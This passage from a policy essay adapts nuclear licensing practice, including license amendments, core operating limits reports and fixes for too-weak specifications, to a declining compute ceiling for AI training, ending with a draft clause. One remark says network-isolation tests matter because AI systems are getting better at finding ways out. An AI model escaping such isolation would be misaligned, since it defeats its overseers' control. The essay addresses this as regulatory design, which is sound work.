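The closest counterpart to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators on September 12, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator with enough access could watch a connection test, compare a job with its declaration, or notice an unanswered alert. But a resident inspector works for the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down, while an embedded evaluator has only the access and authority the company grants. A license could make the arrangement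 enforceable by letting the regulator choose the evaluators, guaranteeing their access, and requiring them to report any breach directly to the regulator.

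## Correcting limits that are wrong or out of date

An inspector can hold an operator only to the limit in the license, even if that limit no longer protects anyone. Reactor limits can need correcting because engineers find errors in old calculations and each new load of fuel changes the core. A compute ceiling would go out of date much faster, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation.

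### How a license amendment works

A reactor operator can make many changes to a plant without asking the NRC, but the technical specifications are part of the license, so changing them requires a license amendment. The operator normally starts the process by applying. According to the NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), a project manager checks the application, issues a public notice and coordinates the technical reviewers. They can ask the operator for more information, and they explain the decision in a safety evaluation. The operator must also notify the state where the plant is.

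The NRC must hold any hearing before it issues an amendment that involves a "significant hazards consideration", which roughly means a significant increase in accident risk or a significant loss of safety margin. It can issue other amendments first and hold the hearing afterwards. The NRC treats this as a procedural test, so passing it doesn't mean the agency has found the amendment safe.

The NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment before it acts. It may act sooner if a delay would force the plant to shut down or reduce power. Under section 50.91, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC can refuse this faster procedure to an operator that created the emergency by applying late.

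A contested amendment can take much longer. New hearing rules apply to cases the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026. They put most amendments on a track for applications that usually have a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Licenses still change often. One NRC order for unit 2 of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania incorporates the specifications "as revised through Amendment No. 316" and gives the operator 90 days to put the latest change into effect.

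### Reducing the number of amendments

The NRC has made correcting limits workable partly by reviewing common changes once. The Technical Specifications Task Force drafts a change to the standard specifications, called a traveler, and the NRC staff write a model safety evaluation for it. Each plant still needs its own amendment, but reviewers can follow the model evaluation. One traveler, TSTF-422, covers more than a dozen specifications, including those for cooling water, ventilation and electrical power. Under the new hearing rules, amendments that rely on approved travelers go on the fastest track.

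The NRC says that a plant that adopts part of the standard specifications should adopt all the related requirements too. This makes it harder for a plant to take a longer deadline without the precautions that justify it. Standard wording would also let an AI regulator draft a single correction for every license if one developer found a loophole in the definition of a training job.

Some reactor limits change every time the operator refuels, because the new core has a different arrangement of fuel. Operators used to need an amendment for each fuel cycle to update these numbers. The NRC's review mostly confirmed that the operator had used an approved method and that the results fitted the safety analysis. The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988) let operators move the numbers into a "core operating limits report" instead, based on a proposal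 from the Oconee plant.

The license still contains the duty to stay within the limits in the report, the list of approved methods for calculating them, and the requirement that the results satisfy the safety analysis. For example, a specification may require the control rods to stay within the range shown in the report. Before each fuel cycle, the operator calculates the range and sends the report to the NRC, but doesn't have to wait for approval. A crew that exceeds a limit in the report has still failed to meet the LCO.

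The NRC has been cautious about extending this freedom. In 1995 it proposed letting operators that met certain criteria run approved methods themselves without first submitting a report showing they were qualified. The NRC's *Issue 183* records that the staff then decided against reducing oversight, partly because operators might apply the methods wrongly. The agency's July 2026 proposal is more permissive. Power Magazine reports that it would let operators change some of the analysis methods in their safety reports without prior approval, provided they used an NRC-approved program for testing models and estimating their uncertainty.

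Test intervals can also move out of the license and into a surveillance frequency control program. The license still requires each test, but the operator keeps the list of intervals and may change them by a named method that uses risk estimates. The intervals must remain short enough to ensure that the plant meets its LCOs. The NRC model names a particular revision of the method, so an operator can't switch to a more lenient one without a license amendment.

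A compute license could treat the connection tests for network isolation in the same way. The tests might start hourly and become less frequent after a long record of passing. But they should become more frequent after a failure, and past passes should count for little when AI systems are getting better at finding ways out.

### When a specification is too weak

Sometimes an operator discovers that it could obey a specification and still be unsafe. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2016), the industry's guide to these cases, defines a nonconservative specification as one that fails to protect the assumptions or conclusions of the safety analysis or the bases. A specification isn't nonconservative merely because another plant has a stricter one.

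When a specification is too weak, the operator must first check that the plant is safe now, because a pump that passes a test based on that specification may still be inoperable. Next, the operator adopts stricter procedures to keep the plant within the correct limit. Some plants also insert a colored page in the specifications to warn staff. These measures are temporary. The operator must then correct the license or, if the rules allow it, revise the safety analysis so that the existing specification is adequate.

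An operator that finds a specification stricter than necessary must still obey it. A compute license should likewise let a developer lower its ceiling on its own authority but never raise it.

Temporary measures can last for years. In October 2009, staff at one plant determined that its limits on coolant pressure and temperature, which keep the reactor vessel warm enough at each pressure, were too weak. They introduced procedures that required higher temperatures than the license did, and planned to do new calculations and request a license amendment. By November 2013, after several delays, they had done neither. The NRC recorded a violation but assigned it the lowest level of safety significance.

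The plant was probably safe during those four years because its staff followed the stricter procedures. But an inspector reading the license would have seen the wrong limits. The regulations require "prompt" correction without defining the word, so a compute license should set a deadline for the amendment request, perhaps 30 days.

Waiting for an industry-wide solution can cause similar delays. In 2006, another plant found a weak limit on the frequency of its emergency generators, but it postponed its amendment request while an owners' group worked on a common solution. The NRC found a violation in 2011 because no common solution had been approved.

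Reactor operators don't have to tell the NRC that a specification is too weak, although they may have to report the plant conditions that resulted. The same rule would be inadequate for AI, because the regulator may have no other way to learn that a model well below the compute ceiling has a capability the ceiling was meant to prevent. The license should require a developer that discovers such a capability to report it, stop training that model, and apply the safeguards the capability calls for. A developer has a stronger reason than a reactor operator to dispute such a finding, because it might have to abandon a training run, whereas stricter procedures cost the operator relatively little.

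### How quickly a compute ceiling would go out of date

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Other estimates are higher, at about 6. For "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model after someone has shown what is possible, estimates range from 16 to 60 times a year.

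If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a ceiling that starts at *L* must fall to *L*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to keep the permitted capability constant. For a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives:

| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
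| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

After two years at the lowest rate, the ceiling would be about half the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. After two years at the highest rate, the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples would reach the ceiling in 12 minutes. Hidden sites also become a much bigger problem as the ceiling approaches 10²⁴.

Choosing among these rates is difficult. If a regulator wants to keep developers from going beyond today's best models, the frontier rates of 3 or 6 may be the better guide. If it wants to stop more developers from reaching a capability that already exists, the catch-up rates are more relevant. Part of catch-up progress probably comes from training on the outputs of stronger models, and in many such cases the draft ceiling adds the stronger model's compute to the total. The ceiling would therefore need to fall somewhat more slowly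 than the catch-up rates imply.

An ordinary amendment is too slow to keep a compute ceiling current. If a review takes 12 months, a ceiling that was right at application is three to six times too high by approval. A four-year delay, like the one over the pressure and temperature limits, would leave it 81 times too high even if progress were only threefold a year.

### Whether a cap would slow the progress

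A regulator might hope that limiting compute would also slow the research that makes the ceiling obsolete. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested this idea on past research. He cataloged 36 innovations in pre-training (the main stage of training, before fine-tuning) used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much total computation the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

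About half of the 36 innovations Barnett examined would still have been possible if total compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if researchers had been limited to eight H100s. Nine needed negligible computation, though some of those required a lot of hardware for brief tests. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, including all the test models in its paper, which is less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

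Barnett counted only the compute used in published experiments. He left out failed attempts, much of the later work to show that an idea holds up at larger scale, the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and innovations in post-training. The research may therefore have used more compute than he found, although researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully. His count also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor improvement, so "half of the innovations" doesn't mean half of the progress.

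Caps may affect research more in the future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

His caps also differ from the draft license's ceiling because they limit the total computation a researcher or company may do in a given period, or the hardware it may own. The draft ceiling limits each model separately and excludes experiments whose weights and data no later model uses. A developer could therefore run thousands of small experiments without coming near the ceiling. The regulator should expect algorithms to keep improving and plan to lower the ceiling.

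### A fixed number, a schedule or a method

A regulator could leave the ceiling at 10²⁶ until someone amends the license, write yearly reductions into the license, or license a method for calculating the ceiling and update the number regularly. The table shows how far each ceiling would, after two years, exceed the level that keeps capability constant. The last row assumes the method measures progress correctly and the regulator updates the number every six months.

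| Design | If the true factor is 3 a year | If the true factor is 6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 9 times too high | 36 times too high |
| Scheduled reduction of 3 times a year | Correct | 4 times too high |
| Method | Up to 1.7 times too high, just before an update | Up to 2.4 times too high, just before an update |

A fixed number is the easiest limit to enforce and gives developers the most certainty. It could work as a temporary measure, or where the regulator accepts that permitted capability will rise. Accepting that rise may be reasonable if safeguards and tests improve at the same rate, but the regulator should state that it is doing so. Otherwise the license gets weaker every year without anyone having decided that it should.

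A schedule for lowering the ceiling is almost as certain, since a developer planning a data center can read the ceiling for 2028 in a license issued in 2026. The reactor limit on fuel temperature is similar, since it falls as the fuel produces energy. But engineers know how fuel ages, while estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20. If progress slowed so that efficiency doubled each year, a schedule that assumed tripling would leave the ceiling 2.25 times too low after two years, and developers would have to stop runs that the regulator had meant to allow.

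A licensed method would adapt to either error. The main objection is that it would give the regulator too much discretion. An official who chose 6 instead of 3 would cut the two-year ceiling by a factor of four, which could make a $3 billion cluster far less useful to its owner. An official under pressure from industry could choose 2. The core operating limits report avoids most of this problem because reactor physics is mature, and two competent engineers who use the same approved method should get similar answers. No method for measuring algorithmic progress is nearly that reliable, and the NRC staff worried that even the reactor methods could be misused.

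The AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power to amend the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it doesn't give a formula. That much discretion is easier to accept for a threshold that only triggers duties than for a ceiling.

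The best choice is probably a schedule that a calculation can adjust within fixed bounds. The schedule lowers the ceiling even if the regulator does nothing, and the bounds limit how much an official can change without a formal amendment.

### A draft clause

This clause replaces the fixed ceiling in the earlier draft. All its numbers are placeholders.

1. *Limit.* The counted operations of any one model shall not exceed the ceiling in the current compute limits report.
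2. *Method.* The ceiling is 1.0 × 10²⁶ × *C*/*C*₀. *C*₀ is the counted operations of a named reference model. *C* is the smallest total with which any developer is known to have matched that model's scores on the listed tests.
3. *Report.* Every six months the regulator shall publish the new ceiling with its calculation, after 30 days of public comment on a draft.
4. *Default.* If the calculation gives a smaller reduction than a factor of 1.7, or the regulator publishes no report on time, the ceiling falls by a factor of 1.7.
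5. *Bounds.* A report may not lower the ceiling by more than a factor of four. A larger reduction, a pause in the schedule or any increase requires a license amendment.
6. *Runs under way.* The ceiling in force when a run starts applies to that run for six months.
7. *Disclosure.* The licensee shall tell the regulator within 30 days if it matches the reference model with fewer operations than the current value of *C*.

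Suppose the reference model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six months later a developer matches its scores with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio is 0.4, so the ceiling falls from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The default reduction, a factor of 1.7 every six months, is close to a factor of 3 a year. The largest reduction allowed without an amendment is a factor of 16 a year, which covers both estimates of frontier progress but only the lowest estimate for catch-up.

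Item 6 follows reactor practice, in which the operator sets the core limits before each fuel cycle. Without this item, a run could become illegal halfway through. The clause also needs a rule for existing models. A model trained lawfully with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP will be above the ceiling within a year or so, and its developer then couldn't train it further, even to refuse dangerous requests. A small allowance for approved safety training would solve that.

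Unlike a reactor operator, the developer doesn't calculate its own limit. Each reactor core is different, so each plant needs its own numbers, but one ceiling can apply to every developer. A developer with unusually efficient methods would also have a reason to hide them if disclosing them lowered only its own ceiling. Item 7 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because disclosure still lowers the disclosing company's ceiling.

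A shift supervisor would see one number at a time, so this clause would be as easy to apply on site as a fixed ceiling. Most disputes would concern the tests in item 2. A developer could train a small model to do well on them, which would make progress look faster than it is and lower the ceiling for its competitors. Keeping some test questions secret would make this harder.

The tests will also become too easy or irrelevant, and the regulator will have to replace the reference model. The NRC has a precedent for checking a method against new evidence. Plants can keep their pressure and temperature limits in a separate report and set them using a method that predicts how brittle the vessel's steel will become. Staff periodically remove steel samples from the vessel and test them. If the measured brittleness exceeds the prediction by more than two standard deviations, the operator should explain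 what that means for the method. An AI regulator could likewise have outside researchers try to match the reference model with less compute than the current report assumes. If they succeeded by a wide margin, the regulator would have to review the method as well as lower the ceiling.
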